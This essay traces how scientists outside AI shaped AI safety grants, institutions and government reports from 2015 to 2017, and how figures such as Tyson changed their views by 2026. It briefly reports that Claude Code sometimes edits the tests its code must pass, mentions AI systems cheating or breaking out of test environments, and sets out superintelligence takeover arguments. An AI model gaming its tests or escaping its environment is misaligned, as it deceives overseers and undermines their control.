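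In January 2016, DeepMind announced that AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go, had beaten the European champion. In March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. The number of AI articles on the ten technology sites jumped in January. The announcement may have contributed, but some of the increase may mean only that editors had started to label such articles "AI." The researchers collected only articles from each site's own AI section, and just 824 of their 22,230 were from before the jump.

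Somebody could get closer to an answer by counting AI stories day by day around May 1 and December 2, 2014, and comparing them with stories about a technology that Hawking had not mentioned. The comparison still wouldn't settle the question, because the scientists and the reporters were reacting to the same events. Hawking and his co-authors began their article with self-driving cars, *Jeopardy!* and record investment, which were already in the news. The press would very likely have written more about AI in those years even if none of the four had discussed it.

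## Research money and institutions, 2015 to 2017

In 2014, Hawking and his co-authors complained that little serious research addressed the risks of advanced AI. By the end of 2016, donors had promised more than $30 million for research on AI's risks and its effects on society. Funding is easier to trace than press coverage because donors usually say how much they gave and when, and sometimes why.

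### A meeting without reporters

Two of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, were cosmologists. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI* lists Hawking, Rees, Musk and Bostrom among the institute's scientific advisers. Volunteers did all the institute's work. The institute held a conference on the future of AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from January 2 to 5, 2015, and Tallinn paid for most or all of it.

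The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists ten people who planned the program with Tegmark. Nine worked in AI, including Russell, Horvitz and the three founders of DeepMind, and the tenth was the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. The organizers admitted no journalists, and nobody could share a speaker's remarks without permission. The sessions covered jobs, law and the arrival of human-level AI. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke at one called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Hawking, Rees and Wilczek are not among the nearly 80 people in the group photograph.

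The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had helped organize the meeting. On January 11 it announced an open letter in its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Hawking, Rees and Musk signed the letter, in which Russell and colleagues recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They did not mention extinction or superintelligence. They cited as precedent a panel of AI researchers that Horvitz and Selman had led in 2008 and 2009, long before the article about *Transcendence*.

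The letter's mild wording made it easy to sign. Three leaders of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, signed it, and so did Horvitz and Etzioni, who did not share Hawking's fears. A signature is therefore poor evidence that someone expected a catastrophe. But the list showed that prominent researchers considered safety a respectable subject, which seems to have mattered to Musk.

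On January 15, ten days after the meeting ended, Musk pledged $10 million. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He said he agreed with them, but he did not mention physicists.

### What the first grants paid for

The institute set aside $6 million of Musk's money for a first round of grants. It asked for initial proposals of no more than 1,000 words by March 1, and nearly 300 teams applied. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, so it added $1,186,000. On July 1, the institute chose 37 teams to share about $7 million, according to Kumar (2015) in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*.

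The biggest sums reported in the news were for policy. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge research center, and $136,000 for a study, led by the political scientist Heather Roff, of how people could keep "meaningful human control" over AI weapons. The other 35 teams received an average of less than $160,000 each.

Tom Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received a grant to work on AI systems that could detect situations their designers had not anticipated and act cautiously. For example, a program trained to label every picture as a cat or a dog will label a horse as one or the other, often with high confidence. Detecting such cases is useful whether or not anybody ever builds a superintelligence, which may help to explain why researchers who disagreed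 about Hawking's warnings could support the same research program.

Open Philanthropy reviewed the grants in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). The funded teams had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organized or attended 87 workshops. Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the competition and now worked for Open Philanthropy, thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Another nine seemed promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself.

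The number of papers doesn't show whether the research made AI safer, though. Open Philanthropy had become more worried that some applicants would relabel their existing work as safety research without changing it. The institute had also told finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong teams withdrew, possibly because the money wasn't worth the effort of applying. Open Philanthropy thought this might be one reason the winners included relatively little work on deep learning. With hindsight, the shortage of deep learning work was a serious gap, because the language models of the 2020s are deep learning systems.

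The letter may also have influenced public funding. An official at the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's academic research, contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and Russell then argued for including some similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy wasn't sure whether the grant competition had played any part.

### Rees's center and Hawking's speech

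Rees and his co-founders had started CSER in 2012, two years before the warnings of 2014. Its experience in writing about catastrophic risks made it well placed to seek a much larger sum when one became available.

In 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in all subjects, invited universities to propose "bold, disruptive thinking." Cambridge won £10 million, about $15 million, for a center on the future of AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), then executive director of CSER, explains in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* that Cambridge developed the proposal at CSER. The new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence would build on the agenda from Puerto Rico but also cover topics beyond catastrophes, such as autonomous weapons and the nature of intelligence. Price would direct it, with branches under Bostrom at Oxford, Russell at Berkeley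 and Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London.

Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it very important that the grant would last ten years. It averaged £1 million a year, which was modest for four universities, but it would pay for about ten new postdoctoral researchers, and people could hope to make a career in the subject.

Hawking opened the center on October 19, 2016. He joked that the history people study so much is "mostly the history of stupidity," and was glad that the center would look at the future of intelligence instead. In 2014 he and a few others had called for more research, he recalled, and "I am very glad that someone was listening to me!" The transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* also contains the passage about undoing the damage of industrialization that he used again in Lisbon a year later.

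He also warned that AI could develop "a will of its own" that conflicted with people's. This warning was less careful than his answer to the teacher on Reddit about malice and competence. But the new center's first projects mostly dealt with nearer-term issues, such as transparency, autonomous weapons and responsible innovation.

### Weapons, principles and a workshop on harm

The Future of Life Institute also published the July 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, which Hawking, Tegmark and thousands of others signed. The signatories wanted governments to agree on a treaty. That November, Britain told a United Nations meeting that it was "not convinced" of the value of new guidelines or legislation, and that existing humanitarian law was enough.

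In January 2017 the institute followed its Puerto Rico meeting with a five-day one at Asilomar, in California. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) describes a two-day workshop at which grant recipients presented their progress, followed by a conference for people from AI, economics, law, ethics and philosophy. The conference attendees drew up a list of 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90 percent of them. One principle was that investment in AI should come with money for research on its beneficial use, and another was that systems able to improve themselves recursively need strict safety measures. Hawking and Musk endorsed the list. Nobody could enforce it, so its value depended on whether companies chose to follow it.

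A month later Krauss, who had been optimistic about thinking machines, hosted a workshop at Arizona State University's Origins Project on how AI could cause harm. Horvitz and Tallinn ran it with him, and Tallinn and Musk helped pay for it. About 40 participants worked through scenarios that seemed possible within 5 to 25 years, such as AI systems manipulating elections or stock markets. For each scenario, one team planned the attack and another the defense.

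Krauss was being consistent, because he had always taken the nearer dangers seriously. Arizona State University quotes his view that people should prepare for "a future that will arrive whether we like it or not." His workshop also shows that scientists did not divide neatly into alarmed ones who called for research and relaxed ones who saw no need for it.

### What Parliament and the White House cited

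Reports on AI from two governments came out on October 12, 2016. One of them, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, quotes the article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek in its introduction. The text names only Hawking and calls the rest "others." It quotes the line about the "worst mistake ever" accurately, whereas io9's headline misquoted it.

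The members began the inquiry because the government had been unable to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. Hawking does not seem to have prompted them. They wrote mostly about more immediate issues, such as jobs, biased software, patients' data and driverless cars.

The research centers had more visible influence on the committee than the article did. CSER, the Future of Life Institute and two Oxford groups jointly submitted written evidence in favor of a commission on AI, modeled on Mary Warnock's early-1980s inquiry into the ethics of in vitro fertilization. The committee cited this evidence and recommended a standing commission at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, had made a similar proposal, so the recommendation cannot be attributed to the centers alone.

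The White House report gave less weight to long-term worries. White House staff advised that concern about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, and in discussing the fear of losing control they mentioned recent warnings from industry leaders, not from scientists. They also recommended, in a passage that MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces, "investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed." MIRI called this "very promising." The recommendation closely resembles the one in the open letter, but that doesn't show that the letter was its source. The White House had also held a workshop on safety and control that June.

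### Would the money have come anyway?

The table gives a rough judgment of what would have happened to each of the main sums if no scientist outside AI had organized a meeting, founded a center or spoken publicly about the dangers.

| Money | Donor | What scientists outside AI did | Would it have come without them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million, January 2015 | Musk | Tegmark convened the meeting and led the institute | Probably for AI safety in some form, but not as these grants |
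| $1.2 million, July 2015 | Open Philanthropy | Tegmark's institute ran the competition | Possibly, but later and by another route |
| £10 million, December 2015 | Leverhulme Trust | Rees co-founded the center that wrote the proposal | Probably not for AI |
| $5.5 million, 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Nothing direct | Probably |

Musk was already alarmed about AI before Hawking's BBC interview, and had given his own warning more than a month earlier. He had recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014, and *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants* says the book partly motivated his gift. CSER (2015) describes him as one of its advisers. In December 2015 he also offered money to OpenAI, a new nonprofit that said it would develop AI for the benefit of humanity (Raw Story, *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'*, 2015). So he would very likely have spent money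 on the problem in some way even without Hawking's interview.

Musk would have been much less likely to give the money to 37 mostly academic teams without Tegmark's institute, which ran the competition and gave him some assurance that serious researchers wanted to take part. He had an obvious reason to credit AI researchers in a press release, because their support made his gift look respectable, but the timing fits his explanation. He pledged the money within two weeks of a conference where he met many of them, and four days after their letter.

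AI researchers could convene such a meeting themselves, as Horvitz had done in 2009. In December 2014 he also announced a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford that he and his wife had endowed. But the 2009 meeting did not lead to a program of grants like Musk's. Tegmark brought the researchers together with Musk, a billionaire who was already worried, and had an institute ready to spend Musk's money. Tallinn paid for the meeting, and Russell and his colleagues gave the effort credibility.

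Open Philanthropy named AI as a priority in March 2015, after Howie Lempel, who worked on its program on global catastrophes, attended the Puerto Rico meeting. In 2017 it concluded that the competition would have gone ahead without its money, but that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the cutoff when it decided to contribute. Dario Amodei, an Open Philanthropy adviser who later co-founded Anthropic, had also argued for ten proposals that reached the second round, and four of those received grants.

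The $5.5 million was for Russell's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* lists the Future of Life Institute and the Leverhulme Trust as the center's other funders. By then Russell was well known for his views on safety and Open Philanthropy had a program on the subject, so they didn't need a physicist to introduce them.

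Rees has a strong claim to credit for the Leverhulme money, but Price and Tallinn have at least as good a claim, and Price led the proposal. The trust would have spent the money anyway, and in the same round it funded centers on subjects including forensic science and climate change. A proposal about AI had to come from people who had already spent some time on the question, and at Cambridge those people were at the center that Rees had helped to found. He probably had more effect on research by helping to found that center than by anything he wrote about machines that year.

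Hawking's influence is the hardest to establish. He lent his name to two advisory boards, two letters and an opening ceremony. The press release about the Leverhulme grant quoted him, but the trust had already decided to award it. His fame may have made donors and university officials more willing to listen, but nobody would have recorded that. The most direct statement that anyone acted on his call is his own joke in Cambridge, and he was not a neutral witness.

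Progress in AI would probably have attracted some research money even if these scientists had kept quiet. Google had bought DeepMind before the 2014 article appeared, and in September 2016 five large technology companies formed the Partnership on AI to study good practice. Without the scientists, though, more of the early money might have gone to studying privacy, bias and jobs rather than machines more capable than people.

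### The "Luddite" award

Some people feared the warnings would cost AI research far more money than they raised. In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, listed ten candidates for its annual Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed textile machinery in the early nineteenth century. ITIF (2015) put "alarmists" about AI, including Musk and Hawking, first on the list. The second entry included Hawking again, for wanting to ban autonomous weapons.

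ITIF (2016) announced in January that the alarmists had won with 27 percent of a public vote. Its president, Robert Atkinson, said that neither man was personally a Luddite. He complained that doomsday scenarios frighten politicians and the public, which was "likely to erode support for more research, development, and adoption." He also found it ironic that hardly anyone invested as much in AI as Musk.

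ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* called the award "dumb." It also noted that the 2014 winners were states that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers, so the foundation was mocking Musk a year after defending his company.

Atkinson's fear was reasonable, however, because public alarm can hold back a technology for decades, as it did with genetically modified crops in Europe. The computer scientist Nick Jennings told the House of Commons committee that scientists had been too slow to engage the public about those crops. Open Philanthropy also saw some risk that work on AI safety would lead to counterproductive regulation, though it expected its own grant to make this less likely.

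But the fear was badly wrong as a forecast about investment. Nine months after the award, the White House published a plan for federal AI research alongside its report, as EPIC's *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) noted. By Stanford University's count, companies around the world invested about $250 billion in AI in 2024, roughly 13 times as much as in 2014. Investment might have grown even faster without the warnings, but there is no sign of a shortage of money.

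The safety grants were too small to divert much money from other research. The US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, while Musk's first round of grants came to $2 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of that amount.

In some cases, fear of AI led people to invest in it. Musk helped start OpenAI partly because he did not want Google to control the technology, and Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. Both companies later built some of the world's most capable models. In these two cases, alarm about AI probably helped speed up its development, rather than slowing it as Atkinson had feared.

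## What the same scientists said from 2018 to 2026

After 2017, OpenAI and Anthropic built much more capable machines, which gave the scientists good reason to reconsider their views. Hawking died in March 2018. Most of the others held roughly the same views as before, although Tegmark came to want a far stronger remedy. Tyson changed his position the most. In 2015 he had apparently agreed with Nye that people could just unplug the machine, but in 2026 he called for a treaty to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

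### Tyson in 2018

Tyson hosts a yearly panel in New York in memory of Isaac Asimov, and the February 2018 panel was about AI. The transcript, the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2018), shows that he deliberately seated three people from industry between two academics, Tegmark and the University of Michigan computer scientist Michael Wellman.

Tyson said his "deepest skepticism" was about consciousness, and again doubted that a machine would acquire it. He argued that nobody understands it even in people, pointing out that bookshops have shelves full of books on consciousness but only about two on gravity. Wellman said he didn't understand consciousness either, but that it was "maybe beside the point," because people would still have to deal with a machine that could do any job as well as they could. Tegmark agreed, saying that whether a machine is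 conscious need not affect how it treats people, though perhaps it should affect how people treat the machine.

Tyson already accepted part of the case for worrying, though. Computers could beat every human at arithmetic and chess, and he expected general AI, if it ever arrived, to be superhuman too. John Giannandrea, who led Google's AI teams, objected that building more superhuman tools does not produce general intelligence. Tyson answered that he was asking what such a machine would be like once it existed, not how to build it.

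Giannandrea's better objection was that a single machine would face some eight billion people who talk and cooperate, and he thought that together they were "way more powerful than a single AGI." Wellman replied that people communicate only through very narrow channels. Linguists have estimated that speech carries about 39 bits of information a second, while a 10-gigabit-per-second computer connection carries roughly 250 million times as much. There could also be more than one machine, since a company can run as many copies as it has chips for.

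The industry panelists described the machines of 2018 accurately. Giannandrea said that a child who learns chess can also play tic-tac-toe, while Google's Go program could not. Ruchir Puri of IBM said his daughters had learned to recognize cats from one picture, and that a computer needed about 750. Today's language models can play both chess and tic-tac-toe and often learn a new task from a few examples, though they still train on far more text than any child hears.

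Tegmark teased the industry panelists with Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make people understand something when their salaries depend on not understanding it. He said that in these debates the academics always thought it might happen and the company people always thought everything would be fine. But a financial motive doesn't make an argument wrong, and Tegmark himself ran an institute that raised money to reduce such risks. The pattern had broken down by 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

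That August, Tyson spent almost three hours on Joe Rogan's podcast. In the transcript from The Singju Post (2018), he lists AI with biology and chemistry among the frontiers worth exploring. He also called the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, a beautiful document. But he said he had become cynical, and saw little point in countries promising not to kill one another in space when they still did so on Earth. He was more hopeful about deflecting asteroids, and wanted every country to pay into a fund for it. He seems to have trusted governments more to cooperate against a common danger than to refrain from attacking each other.

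Tyson took several years to change his mind about AI. In 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, he was still dismissing the idea of machine overlords.

### Tyson in 2026

Tyson's panel discussed AI again in March 2026. According to the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026), the six guests included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Another guest, Kate Crawford, had complained in *Nature* ten years earlier that talk of AI's future distracted researchers from its present harms.

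Soares made much the same argument as Hawking had with his ants. He said AI could go horribly wrong through indifference, "not malice." But he could now point to real behavior, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes edits the tests its code is supposed to pass. Soares said this behavior comes from drives that nobody meant to give the tool. Today's systems pursue such drives clumsily, he said, but a much more capable one could transform the world in pursuit of them, and people would die as a side effect.

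Soares also compared AI companies to engineers who want to build a nuclear plant near your home. When you ask how they will prevent a meltdown, they say that one team is trying to find out what is happening inside the reactor and another is measuring whether it is currently exploding. The teams represent what he sees as the two main kinds of safety research. The comparison is a little unfair, because developers also train their models to behave well, and this usually works. His point is that nobody knows whether this training will still work on a machine smarter than its trainers.

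Cynthia Rush, a statistician at Columbia, was calmer. She said a language model is a mathematical equation with no mind, and that making it larger would not give it lasting goals unless engineers also built extra machinery around it. She was probably right that such machinery matters, but companies had already built some. Claude Code, for example, is a language model with software around it that lets it run commands and continue through a long task.

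Schmidt thought Soares was assuming discoveries that nobody had made. He said that current systems predict the next word and do not choose their own objectives: "We say what it wants." He advised telling a model that cheats to do all the steps. Soares answered, "Sometimes." Schmidt did want a red line where AI begins to improve itself, and expected serious regulation by then. He also remarked that shareholder value "is destroyed when all humans are dead." That is true, but a company could still take a small risk of killing everyone, because it keeps the profits if all goes well and bears only a tiny part of the loss if it doesn't.

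Tyson doubted that AI could be original. He said it can paint a scene as Van Gogh would have, but asked what happens if you want a style unlike that of any artist who has ever lived. One of the panelists, apparently Soares, replied with an example from astronomy. Tycho Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night in the sixteenth century. He could look at the sky, but a program that has to predict his next entry can't, so it would have to work out the laws of planetary motion. Brahe never discovered those laws, which Johannes Kepler later worked out from his records. Training a program to predict what people wrote therefore doesn't limit it to what those people knew.

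In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues at Harvard and MIT tried something similar with simulated orbits. Their program predicted the planets' paths accurately, much as Kepler's laws do, but it had not learned Newton's law of gravity, which explains those paths. So the argument is right about what the training rewards, but a program can do well in training without learning the underlying law.

At the end of the evening, Tyson said he had once thought no computer would ever play chess as well as people, and he recalled how amazing Siri had seemed. He said people absorb each advance and stop noticing it. He had made the same point in 2018 about driverless airport trains, and he expected to see much more AI in daily life by 2030. But he made an exception for machines that exceed all human intelligence, saying, "I have to agree with Nate." He called that branch of AI "lethal," said "No one should build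 it," and said everyone needed to agree to this by treaty.

He based this on the Cold War. Once both sides understood that launching their missiles would kill everybody, he said, they negotiated and reduced their stockpiles. He was fairly confident that people would do the same about AI as its dangers became more real.

Tyson did not say why a superintelligence would be lethal, and seems to have relied on Soares for that. He also did not say why unplugging it would not work, whether he still thought consciousness mattered, how likely the danger was, or how inspectors would enforce a treaty. He did disclose that he had joined a lawsuit against Anthropic for using about nine of his books without permission. That gives him a grievance against an AI company, but it hardly explains why he wanted to ban only superintelligence and not other AI.

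### The Cold War comparison

Arms control is a better precedent than Tyson's remarks to Rogan suggest. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. No country is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit since the treaty he was cynical about.

But countries still built nuclear weapons, even though fear of mutual destruction discouraged them from using them. Soares thinks building a superintelligence would itself be fatal, so his treaty would have to work more like the 1972 convention that bans the development of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed that convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history.

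Governments also agreed about what a hydrogen bomb does, because they had tested hundreds of them. They do not agree about what superintelligence would do, and neither did Tyson's six guests. This matters because a leader's decision whether to build one depends on how likely she thinks a catastrophe is. Suppose a successful superintelligence would be worth 1 to her country and a catastrophe would be worth −20. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at *p*, building looks worthwhile when 1 − *p* is greater than 20*p*, which means *p* is below about 5 percent. Two leaders who agree on these values would therefore decide differently if one put the risk at 2 percent and the other at 10 percent.

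The cautious leader has a further problem if she is sure that a rival will build one anyway. A catastrophe would kill her people whoever caused it, so holding back alone would give up the prize without making them much safer. This is a good reason to want a treaty instead of voluntary restraint. She would also need a way to check that the rival was keeping to it.

Soares said that stopping the race would be easier than nuclear arms control. Checking compliance might be easier for now, because training the best models takes enormous data centers full of chips that only a few factories can make. But more efficient algorithms will keep reducing the number of chips needed to cheat. Persuading people to stop looks harder, because companies earn billions from each better model, while they never made money by selling hydrogen bombs to the public.

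Tyson is confident that people will act as the danger becomes more real, but this also depends on their getting a warning they can survive. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was such a warning, and the next year the superpowers set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests. Incidents in which AI systems cheat or break out of test environments may also serve as warnings, if governments take them seriously.

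### The scientists who had warned

Hawking's last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, came out in October 2018, completed by his colleagues and family from his papers. Its chapter on AI reuses his comparisons with ants and an alien message, so it records his earlier views rather than a new position. It addresses the off switch only through an old joke in which people ask a computer whether there is a God, and the computer says "There is now" and fuses the plug.

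Tegmark continued to describe the danger in much the same way, but his proposed remedy changed a great deal. In 2015 he had asked for research. At the 2018 debate he said he was very optimistic, provided that people's wisdom in managing AI outpaced its growing power. He compared the task to raising children, who don't understand morality at six months and don't listen as teenagers, but whose parents can teach them in the years between. He warned that a machine might go through that stage very quickly, so people needed to plan the lessons in advance.

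In March 2023 his Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. None of the leading companies stopped. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably."

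Two physicists from the earlier debate, Wilczek and Mather, signed the 2025 statement, and the Guardian listed both among the Nobel laureates who signed. Wilczek's signature followed naturally from the 2014 article. In 2015 Mather had expected general AI fairly soon and welcomed the wild ride, so his signature is more consistent with his forecast than with his enthusiasm at the time. News reports did not list Tyson, Krauss, Nye, Kaku or Pinker among the well-known signers, although Tyson called for much the same thing five months later.

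Rees kept campaigning about catastrophic risks in general. He sat on a House of Lords committee that in 2021 urged the British government to prepare much better for extreme events. In later interviews he has seemed less worried about a takeover by machines than about power grids and other networks failing once people let AI control them. Such failures would not require a superintelligence, and this worry is close to his older concern about how easily modern societies break down.

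### The other doubters

In 2025 Krauss, still unconcerned about a takeover, worried that AI would concentrate wealth in a few hands, as Hawking had ten years earlier. Crawford argued at Tyson's 2026 debate that a tiny number of unelected billionaires were deciding what AI would be used for. Someone can hold this view and Soares's too. If a few companies own the best systems, fewer people have to agree before a company takes a dangerous step.

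In 2010 Kaku wanted machines to have a chip that would shut them off if they had murderous thoughts. He has since become more dismissive. In August 2023 he told CNN that chatbots were glorified tape recorders that splice together pieces of what people have put on the web. This was a fair complaint about some of what chatbots wrote at the time, but splicing can't produce a result that nobody has written down, such as the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026.

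Nye seems to have kept his old priorities. His 2022 television series about global disasters, *The End Is Nye*, had six episodes, none about AI.

In November 2026 Pinker and Tegmark both signed a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The Center for AI Safety organized it, as it had the 2023 statement on extinction. Signing did not necessarily mean that Pinker had come to share Tegmark's view.

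Pinker's signature does not show that he has changed his mind since 2018, when he argued at length that fears of runaway AI were confused. Showing that would take a statement from him about extinction, and this one is about a single company. According to The Next Web, it accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also criticized the company for dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. People who want AI to develop faster signed as well, and Pinker could consistently think that Anthropic exaggerates the danger and still criticize it for failing to act on its own warnings.

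### What moved people

New capabilities probably helped change Tyson's mind, since he listed several that had surprised him. But they can't be the whole explanation, because he was still dismissive in 2023, after ChatGPT was released, and Krauss and Kaku watched the same progress without becoming alarmed about a takeover.

He had already heard the argument in 2018, when Wellman and Tegmark told him that a machine could be dangerous without being conscious. Tegmark added that night that a heat-seeking missile has no emotions. In 2026, Soares could add evidence that real systems already did things their makers had not intended.

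The people Tyson talked to may also have influenced his view. Before the 2026 debate he had interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and began warning about AI. StarTalk's *The Origins of Artificial Intelligence with Geoffrey Hinton* presents him as a Nobel laureate and one of the architects of AI, and a warning from such a person is harder to attribute to ignorance of the field. But Tyson also heard other views. He had talked on StarTalk to Adam Becker, a critic of the technology billionaires' visions of the future. He had also known Schmidt for years through their work on a Pentagon advisory board that drew up rules for the military use of AI. At the debate he thanked Schmidt warmly for that work and then sided with Soares.

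Tyson's change of mind is weak evidence that Soares is right, because fashion and friends can sway people too. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a doubter has a 30 percent chance of becoming alarmed if the danger is real and a 15 percent chance if it isn't. Someone who put the danger at 10 percent should then raise that figure to about 18 percent after hearing about Tyson. But Krauss, Kaku and Pinker have not publicly changed their minds about a takeover, and counting them brings the figure back down to about 11 percent. Real people also influence one another, so each case counts for less than this calculation assumes. The press reports when a famous doubter changes sides but rarely when one doesn't, so people who follow the debate through headlines will tend to count only the converts.
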